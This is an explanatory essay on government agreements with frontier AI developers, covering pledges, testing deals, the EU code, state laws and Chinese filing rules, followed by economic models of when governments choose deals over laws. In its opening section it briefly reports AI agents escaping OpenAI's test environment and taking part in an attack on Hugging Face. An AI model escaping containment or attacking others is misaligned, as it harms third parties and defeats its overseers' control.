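# Why governments make voluntary or binding agreements with AI developers, and what shapes their willingness to negotiate

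## The kinds of agreement and who negotiates them

Since 2023, governments have made agreements with the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some agreements are promises that executives sign at a press event. Others are contracts that a court can enforce, or laws whose wording the companies helped to settle. Which systems count as frontier changes as the technology advances. The first pledges to the White House covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

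Governments bargain mainly over three dangers. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help someone break into a hospital or a power company. One with expert knowledge of biology or chemistry might help an amateur make a weapon. The third danger is loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes. In one case in the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company.

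A government that wants a say over such dangers can ask or it can compel, and there are several steps in between.

### Five forms, from pledge to statute

The public pledge, or voluntary commitment, has the least legal force. It is a promise to a government that no law requires the company to make. Senior executives usually sign, often beside a president or a minister, and the promises tend to be broad, such as testing models before release, guarding them against theft, and telling the public what they can and cannot do. Fifteen companies made eight such promises to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept them. The pledge itself carries no penalty, so a company that breaks it risks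 little beyond its reputation, unless it has also misled its customers, which consumer-protection law may punish.

Voluntary pledges spread quickly. Canada's government issued a voluntary code in 2023 for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. The G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers everywhere the same year. Both codes are pledges because neither rests on a legal duty. The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 are also pledges, as is the accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

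Pledges play a real part in governing AI. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls them the mechanism that governs the most capable systems. That judgement deserves somewhat less weight now, because it dates from April 2026, before the European Union could fine anyone under its rules for these models.

A testing agreement gives a government body access to a model, often before release, so that its staff can evaluate the risks. In the United States that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, MeriTalk reports, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers frequently provide their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Most pledges don't provide for this kind of check,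 but the evaluators check only the model, and their findings don't oblige the company to act. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. CAISI could not revoke a licence or impose a fine if a developer stopped handing over its models.

Signing a code of practice is voluntary, as with a pledge, but the code sets out how companies can meet a legal duty that applies whether or not they sign. The main example is *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published. It covers duties under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and must show by other means that it meets its duties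 on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, which did not change its duties under the Act. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025).

The Commission's AI Office checks developers' compliance. It prefers to start with technical talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model taken off the market. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

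Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but companies are under some pressure to do it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, given that Meta stayed out, but the complaint has some merit because a company that declines gives up a known way of satisfying the regulator and has to find another.

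An enforceable undertaking is a promise negotiated with a regulator or prosecutor that has legal consequences if broken. The leading AI example came out of a corporate reorganisation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have objected. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains what Bonta got for not objecting:

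- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board keeps the authority to halt the release of a model.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission at the new company.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review such changes and send the nonprofit the bill.

The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes over the agreement, which neither side can end alone. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given his office accurate information, so a false statement could reopen the matter.

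Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, a developer in talks with the AI Office over a serious risk can offer commitments to reduce it. The European Commission may then make those commitments binding and close the matter.

The negotiated statute, at the far end of the range, is a law whose terms legislators and governors settle partly in talks with the companies it will bind. Companies don't sign it, but it applies to every developer that meets its definitions, including those that fought it, and the legislature sets the penalty for a breach. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is the most relevant example here because it exposes large developers to penalties for breaking their own published safety frameworks.

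Under that design, one form of agreement can turn into another, because a company's own promise acquires legal force. This may also weaken the promise, since a company has reason to promise less once someone can fine it for falling short. OpenAI already had a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. Under the older policy, for instance, OpenAI works with outside parties on evaluations, while under the newer one it "may" seek their input. This is one case, and the account comes from a critic.

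### Who bargains for the government

Several government offices with different powers negotiate these agreements, and a developer's agreement with one does not settle matters with the others.

A president or prime minister can reach an agreement fastest, because a pledge needs no vote in the legislature and no public consultation. Vice President Harris met the heads of leading AI labs in May 2023, and by 21 July the White House had announced pledges from seven companies. An American president cannot fine a company for breaking a rule that Congress never made, but can direct federal agencies and use powers granted by existing statutes. President Biden did so in an executive order on AI in October 2023, which the White House described as building on the pledges. Wang and colleagues class that order as a mandatory measure. Biden's successor rescinded it, but nobody undid the voluntary pledges.

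An agreement with the president does not remove state laws either. Overriding them with federal law, known as federal preemption, generally takes an act of Congress or an agency rule made under one. A prime minister with a parliamentary majority has more control over legislation than a president does and can threaten a bill with more confidence, though parliament still has to pass it.

Legislatures can create general duties, but they do so slowly. After years of drafting, the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year after that. In Washington, House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting that produced the 2026 accord but did not sign it, and a president's signature does not commit Congress. This matters more since Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms,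 as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Regulators can use only the powers a legislature has given them, and only once those powers take effect. By May 2026, European Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but still had no access to it. OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on the companies' goodwill. By November the Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect. It was pressing both companies for details of their safety incidents and could fine them for misleading answers.

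A regulator can also investigate AI companies while the president is seeking good relations with them. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord. The agency's chairman had attended the lunch. This account comes from AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the accord and to the companies' safety campaign.

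In the American states, the two offices that matter most are the governor and the attorney general. A governor signs or vetoes bills and can hold out for amendments before signing. An attorney general, the state's chief law officer, can act without a new statute if existing law provides grounds. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had grounds because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened the review in October 2024 and finished it in October 2025, with a set of conditions much like California's. This was much slower than the 2023 pledges, which took about eleven weeks, but the two attorneys general obtained specific terms and a legal basis for enforcing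 them. Few other attorneys general could do the same, because they have nothing comparable to withhold from a developer with no charity in its structure and no pending reorganisation.

### China's filing system

China leaves developers less to negotiate. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require any generative AI service offered to the public that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Providers assess themselves against a national list of safety requirements and submit the report when they file. In practice, most of this has to happen before launch, because app stores must verify compliance before they list a service and the internet regulator may take down one that has not filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*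 (2026).

These rules still applied in November 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports that the national register held 1,245 services by the end of October. Another 955 applications were on local registers because they run on models already filed. By July, a campaign by the regulator had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Under the Measures, officials can order corrections and suspend a service if its provider refuses.

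So a Chinese developer does not choose whether to promise a safety assessment. It can still try to influence rules that are not yet final, such as the general AI law that the state planning agency said in July it would work on faster. The existing system also has a large gap by the standards of the Western agreements. The Measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. Influence over opinion triggers an assessment, and political content is high on the list of concerns. The Measures therefore do not cover an unreleased model that could help make a pathogen. American testing agreements have less legal force but cover unreleased models.

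### Main agreements, July 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Agreement | Parties | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | US president; seven companies, eight more in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | Public pledge |
| September 2023 | Canada's voluntary code on advanced generative AI | Canadian government; companies that choose to sign | Public pledge |
| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | G7 governments, addressed to developers | Public pledge |
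| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Governments at the summit; AI companies | Public pledge |
| August 2024 | First US testing agreements, later renegotiated | US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI); OpenAI, Anthropic | Testing agreement |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission; more than 20 companies, without Meta | Code of practice |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | State legislature and governor; binds large developers | Negotiated statute |
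| October 2025 | OpenAI restructuring terms | Attorneys general of California and Delaware; OpenAI | Enforceable undertaking |
| May 2026 | Further US testing agreements | CAISI; Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Testing agreement |
| July 2026 | Illinois AI safety act | State legislature and governor; binds developers | Negotiated statute |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US president; heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Public pledge |

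## Why a government may prefer a deal to a law

A government that accepts a pledge when it could seek a law seems to be giving something up. Lars Gårn Hansen, a Danish economist, studied the same puzzle in European pollution policy, where governments of the 1980s and 1990s often made agreements with industry associations instead of regulating them. Hansen (2005), in *Aspects of the political economy of environmental voluntary agreements*, offers three explanations:

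- **Efficiency.** Companies can reach a given standard more cheaply when they choose the methods themselves, and the two sides share the saving.
- **Policy disagreement.** The executive wants a different policy from the one the legislature would pass, and it gets closer to that policy by bargaining with industry than by compromising with the opposition.
- **Responsibility shifting.** The government expects criticism over the policy and uses the agreement to move some of the blame to the companies.

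Only the efficiency explanation implies that the public gains from a deal. A deal made for either of the other reasons can cost more and protect people less than the law it replaces, yet the government and the industry may both prefer it.

### A model of the choice

Hansen's model can be written very simply if it leaves out taxes. Let R be the level of protection and C the cost to the company of providing it. Then:

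- Company's utility = −C
- Government's utility = −C + δg × R
- Legislature's utility = −C + δc × R

The government and the legislature both care about protection and the company's costs. They can differ only in the weight they put on protection, which is δg for the government and δc for the legislature. The legislature's weight represents the outcome of all the bargaining over a law, including any influence the government has on it. So δg and δc can be equal because everyone agrees, or because the government dominates the legislature.

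In the full model, a law can also raise tax revenue, and a government can give up the tax in exchange for more protection. The version without taxes fits AI better because the main AI safety bills in Congress in September 2026 would require developers to take steps such as publishing safety frameworks or submitting to tests, judging by Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

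Hansen assumes that an agreement stops the law from going ahead, and that both sides can foresee what the law would have been. The government can threaten only what it would actually do if the talks failed.

Suppose C = R²/2, so that each extra unit of protection costs more than the last, and δc = 6. The legislature chooses R = 6, which maximizes 6R − R²/2. Complying with that law costs the company 18, so it will accept any deal that costs it 18 or less, meaning any R up to 6.

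A government that cares less about protection than the legislature does, with δg = 4, illustrates the disagreement explanation. The law is worth 4 × 6 − 18 = 6 to this government. A deal is worth 4R − R²/2, which is at least 6 when R is between 2 and 6, so the bargaining range, the set of terms that both sides prefer to what they expect without a deal, runs from 2 to 6. Hansen picks a point in this range with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If they have equal bargaining power, the deal is at about R = 3.5, well below the 6 that the law would have required.

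A government that cares more than the legislature, with δg = 8, values the law at 8 × 6 − 18 = 30. A deal is worth at least that much to it only if R is 6 or more, and the company refuses anything above 6. The only deal both would accept is therefore R = 6, which the law would have required anyway, so neither gains. This government would like a stricter policy than the legislature will pass, but it has nothing to offer the company in return.

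The threat of public criticism can make a deal possible. Suppose passing the law would set off an industry campaign that reduces the safety-minded government's utility by 5 units, while a company that has signed a deal can no longer credibly criticize it. The law is then worth 25 to the government instead of 30, and both sides would now accept deals from about R = 4.3 to R = 6. With equal bargaining power, they agree on about R = 5.1. The government therefore accepts less protection than the law would have provided, even though it wanted more.

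The fixed 5 simplifies Hansen's criticism term. In the original, criticism grows in proportion to the company's losses and also hurts the legislature, which therefore passes a weaker law. If the term is scaled so that a cost of 18 produces 5 units of criticism, the law drops to about R = 4.7, and the safety-minded government accepts deals from about 3.9 up to that level. The conclusion is the same, but both the law and the acceptable deals provide less protection.

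The efficiency explanation depends on a separate parameter, c, which measures how costly it is for industry to carry out the policy itself. Suppose c = 0.8, so the company's cost under a deal is (0.8R)²/2. Matching the law's R = 6 then costs 11.5 instead of 18, and the company would accept anything up to R = 7.5. Even a government that agrees entirely with the legislature (δg = 6) gains from deals between R = 3.75 and R = 7.5, some of which protect people better than the law would.

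Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, finds that letting the legislature veto deals blocks every harmful deal when public criticism plays no role. In the first example, the legislature values the law at 18 and the deal at R = 3.5 at about 15, so it would refuse the deal. But the veto is less reliable when criticism matters, because legislators also escape blame when industry takes over and may approve a deal that leaves the public worse off.

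These judgements about harm depend on the assumption that the legislature's priorities are the best available estimate of the public's. Hansen defends this assumption by pointing to the division of powers and to open debate. Anyone who thinks a particular legislature is paralysed, or captured by an interest group, has less reason to regret a deal that bypasses it.

### Goals that both sides expect to miss

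Criticism can also come from campaigners who want more protection. In this part of the model, Hansen separates the goal the parties announce from the protection the company delivers. The public rewards an ambitious goal when it is announced and later punishes any shortfall, which counts double. The government gains s from each unit of praise and loses s from each unit of criticism. For the company, the corresponding amount is sf.

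A government that passes a law is judged first on what it announces and later on what it delivers. If it announces one unit of protection that it will not deliver, it gains s now and loses 2s later, so it sets goals it can meet. Under an agreement, the government shares the credit for the announcement, but only the company is blamed for the shortfall. Each extra unit of protection promised but not delivered therefore gains the government s and leaves the company with a net loss of sf (praise worth sf, then criticism worth 2sf).

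If the company minds criticism less than the government does, the two can make a trade. The company agrees to an impressive goal and takes the blame for missing it. In return, the government accepts less protection than the law would have required, or gives up some tax. Hansen calls this failure "planned" because it is an implicit part of the bargain. In the 1997 version, the penalty on the company grows with the square of the shortfall, which limits how far the two sides will exaggerate the goal.

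The stronger campaigners are, the more a government wants someone else to take the blame, and the weaker the protection it will accept in exchange. A pressure group can therefore harm its own cause by becoming more powerful.

### Evidence from 19 pollution agreements

Hansen tested the model using telephone interviews with researchers who had published case studies of voluntary agreements. The interviewers found these researchers by asking each one to suggest others. They completed 20 interviews, 19 of them about agreements with industry associations. The cases included Dutch agreements on packaging, a German one on scrapped cars and a Norwegian one on greenhouse gases from aluminium plants.

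The interviewers asked what the government would have done if the agreement had failed:

| Likely alternative to the agreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct regulation | 9 |
| Regulation, but of an unclear type | 3 |
| A tax | 1 |
| Unclear whether there would have been regulation | 3 |
| No answer | 3 |

In 13 cases, the researchers thought that some regulation would otherwise have followed. Hansen takes this to mean that most of the agreements probably changed what companies did. The version of the model without taxes is the relevant one, since only one government was threatening a tax.

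Disagreement with the legislature was probably not the main reason for the deals. If it had been, governments friendly to industry should have made most of them, and opposition parties should have objected. But five governments were more favourable to firms than the opposition was, five were less favourable and six were no different. Opposition parties disapproved of using an agreement in only 3 of the 16 cases with an answer. Environmental groups disapproved in 9 of 17 cases and approved in none.

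Hansen then compared the correlations that each explanation implies with those in the data:

| Correlation | Which explanation implies it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger industry lobby, less approval of the deal by environmental groups | Blame shifting to avoid industry criticism | Not found (+0.17, p = 0.51) |
| Stronger environmental groups, less approval by them | Blame shifting to avoid campaigners' criticism | Found (−0.86, p < 0.001) |
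| Stronger environmental groups, less confidence that the goals will be met | Same | Right direction, not significant (−0.37, p = 0.15) |
| Firms more concerned about their image, more confidence in the goals | Same | Right direction, not significant (+0.31, p = 0.28) |
| Greener government, more approval by environmental groups | All of them | Found (+0.60, p = 0.01) |
| Firms more concerned about their image, more approval by environmental groups | All of them | Not found (+0.10, p = 0.74) |

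The striking result for strong environmental groups only moderately supports responsibility shifting. Strong groups may oppose agreements because they expect to do better in a legislature, where they have influence, than in private talks between officials and industry. The same researcher also supplied both ratings for each case, so a researcher's sympathy with the campaigners could have produced part of the correlation. Hansen also measured confidence indirectly, counting a group as lacking confidence if it thought better of the goals than of the agreement as a way to reach them.

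Hansen acknowledges that the sample is small and far from random, and that the study "by no means" tests the model vigorously. The study also contains no measurements of pollution or compliance costs, so it cannot show that the agreements delivered less than a law would have, a conclusion that comes from the model.

Another difficulty in applying the results to AI is that Hansen assumes an industry association can make its members comply. Frontier developers sign as individual rivals, and none can discipline the others.

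### Fast technical change and pilots for later law

The efficiency explanation is appealing for AI because a rule about testing can be out of date before a legislature finishes writing it. Jeff Zients, President Biden's chief of staff, called the technology "a moving target" in July 2023 and already expected to need another round of commitments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*. Hansen's parameter covers only the cost of carrying out a policy, but officials also cared about how soon they could get any policy in place and about the danger of writing the wrong rule into law.

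The forecaster Peter Wildeford makes the fullest case for starting with promises in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. He argues that it is difficult to regulate harms that nobody has studied well, and cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. Full reviews under the act can take more than four or five years, lawsuits can add to the delay, and the reviews have held up clean energy projects that would help the environment. If companies first try a practice voluntarily, legislators can see whether it works before they make it compulsory.

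Wildeford's model for this is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations and regulators later built on them. In AI, a company writes its own safety policy, governments gather such policies into joint commitments, and the workable practices become normal in the industry. If some companies still don't follow these practices, or the practices prove too weak, a legislature can write them into law and add to them.

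Promises may have some legal effect even before that. Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do, so skipping a precaution that most developers have adopted can count against a company. Some misuse of AI is also already illegal. When a political consultant used a fake recording of Biden's voice to discourage voters in New Hampshire, regulators fined him $6 million under a 1991 law on robocalls.

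Wildeford also sets out some serious objections. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, whereas AI systems can go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. Companies also face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone were careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful. Most important, a pilot program works by letting people learn from failures. A dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law, but a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody able to pass a similar law. Wildeford concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start but probably have to become binding.

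California is the best example of voluntary AI commitments becoming law. By the Paris summit, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published safety frameworks of some kind. Seven months later, SB 53 gave large developers' frameworks legal force. In Congress, a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to publish such frameworks, though it would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Another bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was doing some of this informally and that the bill would "firm it up".

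This is decent evidence that later laws take their content from voluntary practice, but much weaker evidence that voluntary practice causes governments to pass them, since California might have legislated just as soon without it. A less flattering reading is that companies that write the first version of a rule get a law that requires little beyond what they already do.

A pilot should also produce information, and the 2023 commitments to the White House were badly designed for this. They included no monitoring, so Congress could learn little from them about which promises were practical.

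Voluntary promises do not always lead to law. *Why Do Governments Select Voluntarism* studied five environmental cases in Québec. In two of them, law replaced a voluntary scheme, though in one of these the decision to require cuts in greenhouse gases had not yet taken effect. In another case, a voluntary programme replaced a law. In the remaining two, nothing had clearly replaced the voluntary scheme.

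The British government planned the step that Wildeford recommends. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers said their bill would make the companies' existing voluntary agreements legally binding, according to Steptoe's *The UK's AI framework still in developmental stages*. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* reports that the government's legislative programme in May 2026 contained no such bill. When a pilot has no end date, it is hard to tell whether the government is still testing the approach or has decided not to legislate.

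AI is advancing at the same pace for every government, so that pace cannot explain why some choose deals and others choose laws. Rapid change is a good argument for flexible rules, but a government can make rules flexible and still impose a legal duty. The European Union did this by legislating first and leaving much of the technical detail to a code of practice.

### A deadlocked Congress

The disagreement explanation does not fit the 2023 commitments well. It requires an executive that wants less protection than the legislature would impose, but Biden was asking Congress for more. On the day the commitments were announced, he said that managing the risks would "require some new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The commitments were meant to address the risks immediately while a longer push for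 legislation continued, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. In the worked example, a government that wants more protection than the legislature does gains nothing from a deal, at least until criticism is added to the example.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) offers a better model, treating agreements as weak tools that a government may use when political opposition blocks a stronger policy. The executive in this case isn't trying to avoid a law, because no law is coming.

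As the worked example shows, if there will be no law, the company loses nothing by refusing a deal, so it will accept only terms that don't burden it. To get more, the government has to offer something else, which in Lyon's account is modest technical help and good publicity. A government facing a deadlocked legislature should therefore expect promises close to what companies are already doing. If a law is uncertain but possible, the company will make some concessions to prevent it.

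The AI commitments seem to include many steps that companies were already taking. Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, reported that White House officials admitted in 2023 that some of the companies had already put some of the commitments into practice. But the deal did add something, because not all of the companies had previously agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, noted that many of the executives who signed the White House accord of September 2026 were already taking the steps it listed.

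Congress was stuck when Trump signed that accord. Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same day, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had come to a standstill. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up a bill until after the election. Within two days, a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

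But deadlock explains less here than it does for 2023, because Trump did not want a restrictive law. Neither did Speaker Johnson, who thought the companies could regulate themselves. A president who agrees with legislative leaders does not need a deal to get around them. Trump may have been looking ahead to a less friendly Congress, since the accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

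The new Congress, which sits from January 2027, will be a much better test because the situation will be close to the one Hansen describes, in which the executive puts less weight on protection than the legislature does. The Democratic majorities want safeguards that Trump has resisted. Leading proposals include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

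It is not identical, because a president can veto a bill and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In the model, δc would therefore be lower than Democrats alone would choose. The parties may also disagree less than the public argument suggests. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that members of both parties support bills that would make risk frameworks compulsory for frontier developers, although it calls the timing of any law uncertain. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March.

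Deadlock in Parliament does not explain Britain's delay in passing an AI law. Labour had a large majority in the House of Commons and a manifesto promise to legislate, but it still had no bill by May 2026.

### Who takes the blame

Responsibility shifting is the hardest explanation to test, because officials who shift blame have good reason to describe it as something else.

Hansen argues, in part, that a company cannot easily attack a policy it has signed. Meta's record is consistent with this. Bloomberg Government reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the White House commitments an "important first step" in 2023. Two years later his successor attacked the EU code of practice, which Meta had refused to sign. But the EU code demanded more and is tied to a law with fines, so Meta may simply have disliked it more.

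Statements about responsibility give mixed evidence for Hansen's mechanism. In a post that Sanger quotes, David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, praised the accord because the companies were "accepting responsibility for the safe development of their products". That almost describes the mechanism, although Sacks had left the White House by then and may only have meant that the companies would take more care. Two weeks before the accord, however, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Such claims would make it harder for a politician to pass the blame for an accident to others.

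Biden also publicly kept some of the responsibility by calling the commitments a "promising step" and saying there was much more work to do. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the administration knew pledges alone would not be enough and issued an executive order for that reason. Buchanan has an interest in saying so, but the order did follow within about three months.

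Environmental groups in Hansen's sample tended to think worse of the agreement than of its goals, and campaigners reacted similarly to the 2023 commitments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, welcomed Biden's use of presidential authority but said that voluntary commitments were "not enough" for big technology companies (EPIC, 2023). We can infer little about Biden's motives from this, because a group that wants binding rules would say the same about an efficient deal, or about the best deal a president could get while Congress was deadlocked.

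The theory also requires companies to mind criticism less than the government does. That may have been true of some polluters that consumers had never heard of. It is less clearly true of a company such as Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that many on Wall Street expected to exceed $2 trillion. Such a company could lose a lot if the public blamed it for a disaster, so it would probably demand large concessions from the government in return for taking the blame.

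Planned failure would be especially hard to detect in AI. A pollution agreement usually contains a number, such as a percentage of packaging to recycle, that anyone can compare with the result. Diamond reported that some of the 2023 commitments were not specific. A company can do very little and still claim to have kept a promise that has no clear target.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

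The most useful evidence on whether voluntary agreements are more efficient than laws would compare what a developer spends on the same test or security measure under each. This comparison is becoming possible now that California and the EU have binding rules. If governments intend their agreements as pilots, the agreements would have an end date or a review date, somebody would collect data on compliance, and later bills would keep the practices that worked and drop the others.

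Policy disagreement and deadlock can look alike, because in both cases the executive makes a deal while Congress argues, but the timing and content of the deals differ. If Trump makes new agreements in 2027 just as a strict bill gains support, and leading Democrats attack them as a substitute for the bill, that would be evidence for disagreement. Deadlock is the better explanation if agreements appear when bills have no chance of passing, add little to what companies already do, and come from a president who keeps asking for legislation.

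Evidence for responsibility shifting would come mostly from what happens after something goes wrong. Officials who had signed an agreement would point to the companies' promises, and voters would have to accept this and blame the government less than they would have under a law. Survey experiments could test voters' reactions without waiting for an accident, by describing the same incident with and without a prior agreement. A missed goal alone wouldn't show that a failure was planned, because companies also miss goals when costs rise or a rival moves faster. That would take records from the time of signing, such as internal forecasts, showing that both sides expected less than they announced.

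## How the threat of legislation sets the terms

In Hansen's model, both sides know that a law will follow if the talks fail. In practice a bill can die in committee or run out of time, so a company deciding whether to sign has to judge how likely the law is. The economists Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, build their model around that judgement. If there is no agreement, a law passes with probability p. The company therefore accepts a deal only if:

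Cost of the deal ≤ p × cost of the law

Their later journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), is the starting point for most subsequent models. It treats p as fixed by factors outside the negotiations.

### How the bargaining range moves with p

In the version of Hansen's example where the government and the legislature agree (δg = δc = 6), the law would require R = 6 and cost the company 18. If no law passes, the company does nothing. Since the law passes with probability p, the company expects to pay 18p without a deal. A deal costs it R²/2, so it will accept any R up to 6√p.

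The government also values the law at 18, so it expects 18p if the talks fail. It values a deal at 6R − R²/2, so it will accept any R of at least 6(1 − √(1 − p)).

| Probability of a law (p) | Least the government accepts | Most the company accepts | Deal with equal bargaining power | Average protection without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
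| 0.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Uncertainty alone makes a deal worthwhile here. None of Hansen's three reasons for a deal applies, since the two branches of government agree, the deal doesn't make compliance cheaper, and nobody is avoiding blame. At p = 0.5, the company has an even chance of paying nothing or paying 18, which averages 9. A guaranteed R = 3 gives the public the same protection on average but costs the company only 4.5, because each additional unit of protection costs more than the one before. Segerson and Miceli find that with a single company, some mutually beneficial deal always exists.

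The threat of legislation determines the range of possible deals, and bargaining power determines where in that range the deal falls. At p = 0.5, equal power gives R = 3. R rises to about 3.5 if the government has three-quarters of the power and falls to about 2.5 if it has one-quarter. A stronger threat helps the government more than greater bargaining power does. At p = 0.1, a government with all the power gets R = 1.9, hardly more than a government with no power gets at p = 0.5.

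If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the deal protects people more than the law would have on average when p is below 0.5, and less when p is above 0.5. Someone who cares only about protection should therefore worry most about deals made when a law is likely. The government in the example still gains from such a deal because it also counts the company's costs.

Segerson and Miceli also allow for agreements that are cheaper to comply with than laws. In the earlier example with c = 0.8, matching the law's R = 6 costs the company about 11.5 under a deal instead of 18. The company would accept the law's full standard once p reached 0.64, because the expected cost of the law would then be 0.64 × 18, or about 11.5. In Segerson and Miceli's own model, a likely enough law makes the best outcome for society possible but doesn't guarantee it.

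The company's decision depends on its own estimate of how likely legislation is to pass. A minister who privately expects a bill to pass gains no leverage from that if the company's lobbyists expect it to fail.

### Lobbying and broken deals

Companies can spend money on lobbying to make legislation less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the economist Matthieu Glachant models an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby competing to influence the legislature, which determines p, the probability that the law passes. In this model, a voluntary agreement always emerges and leaves society better off than the law would.

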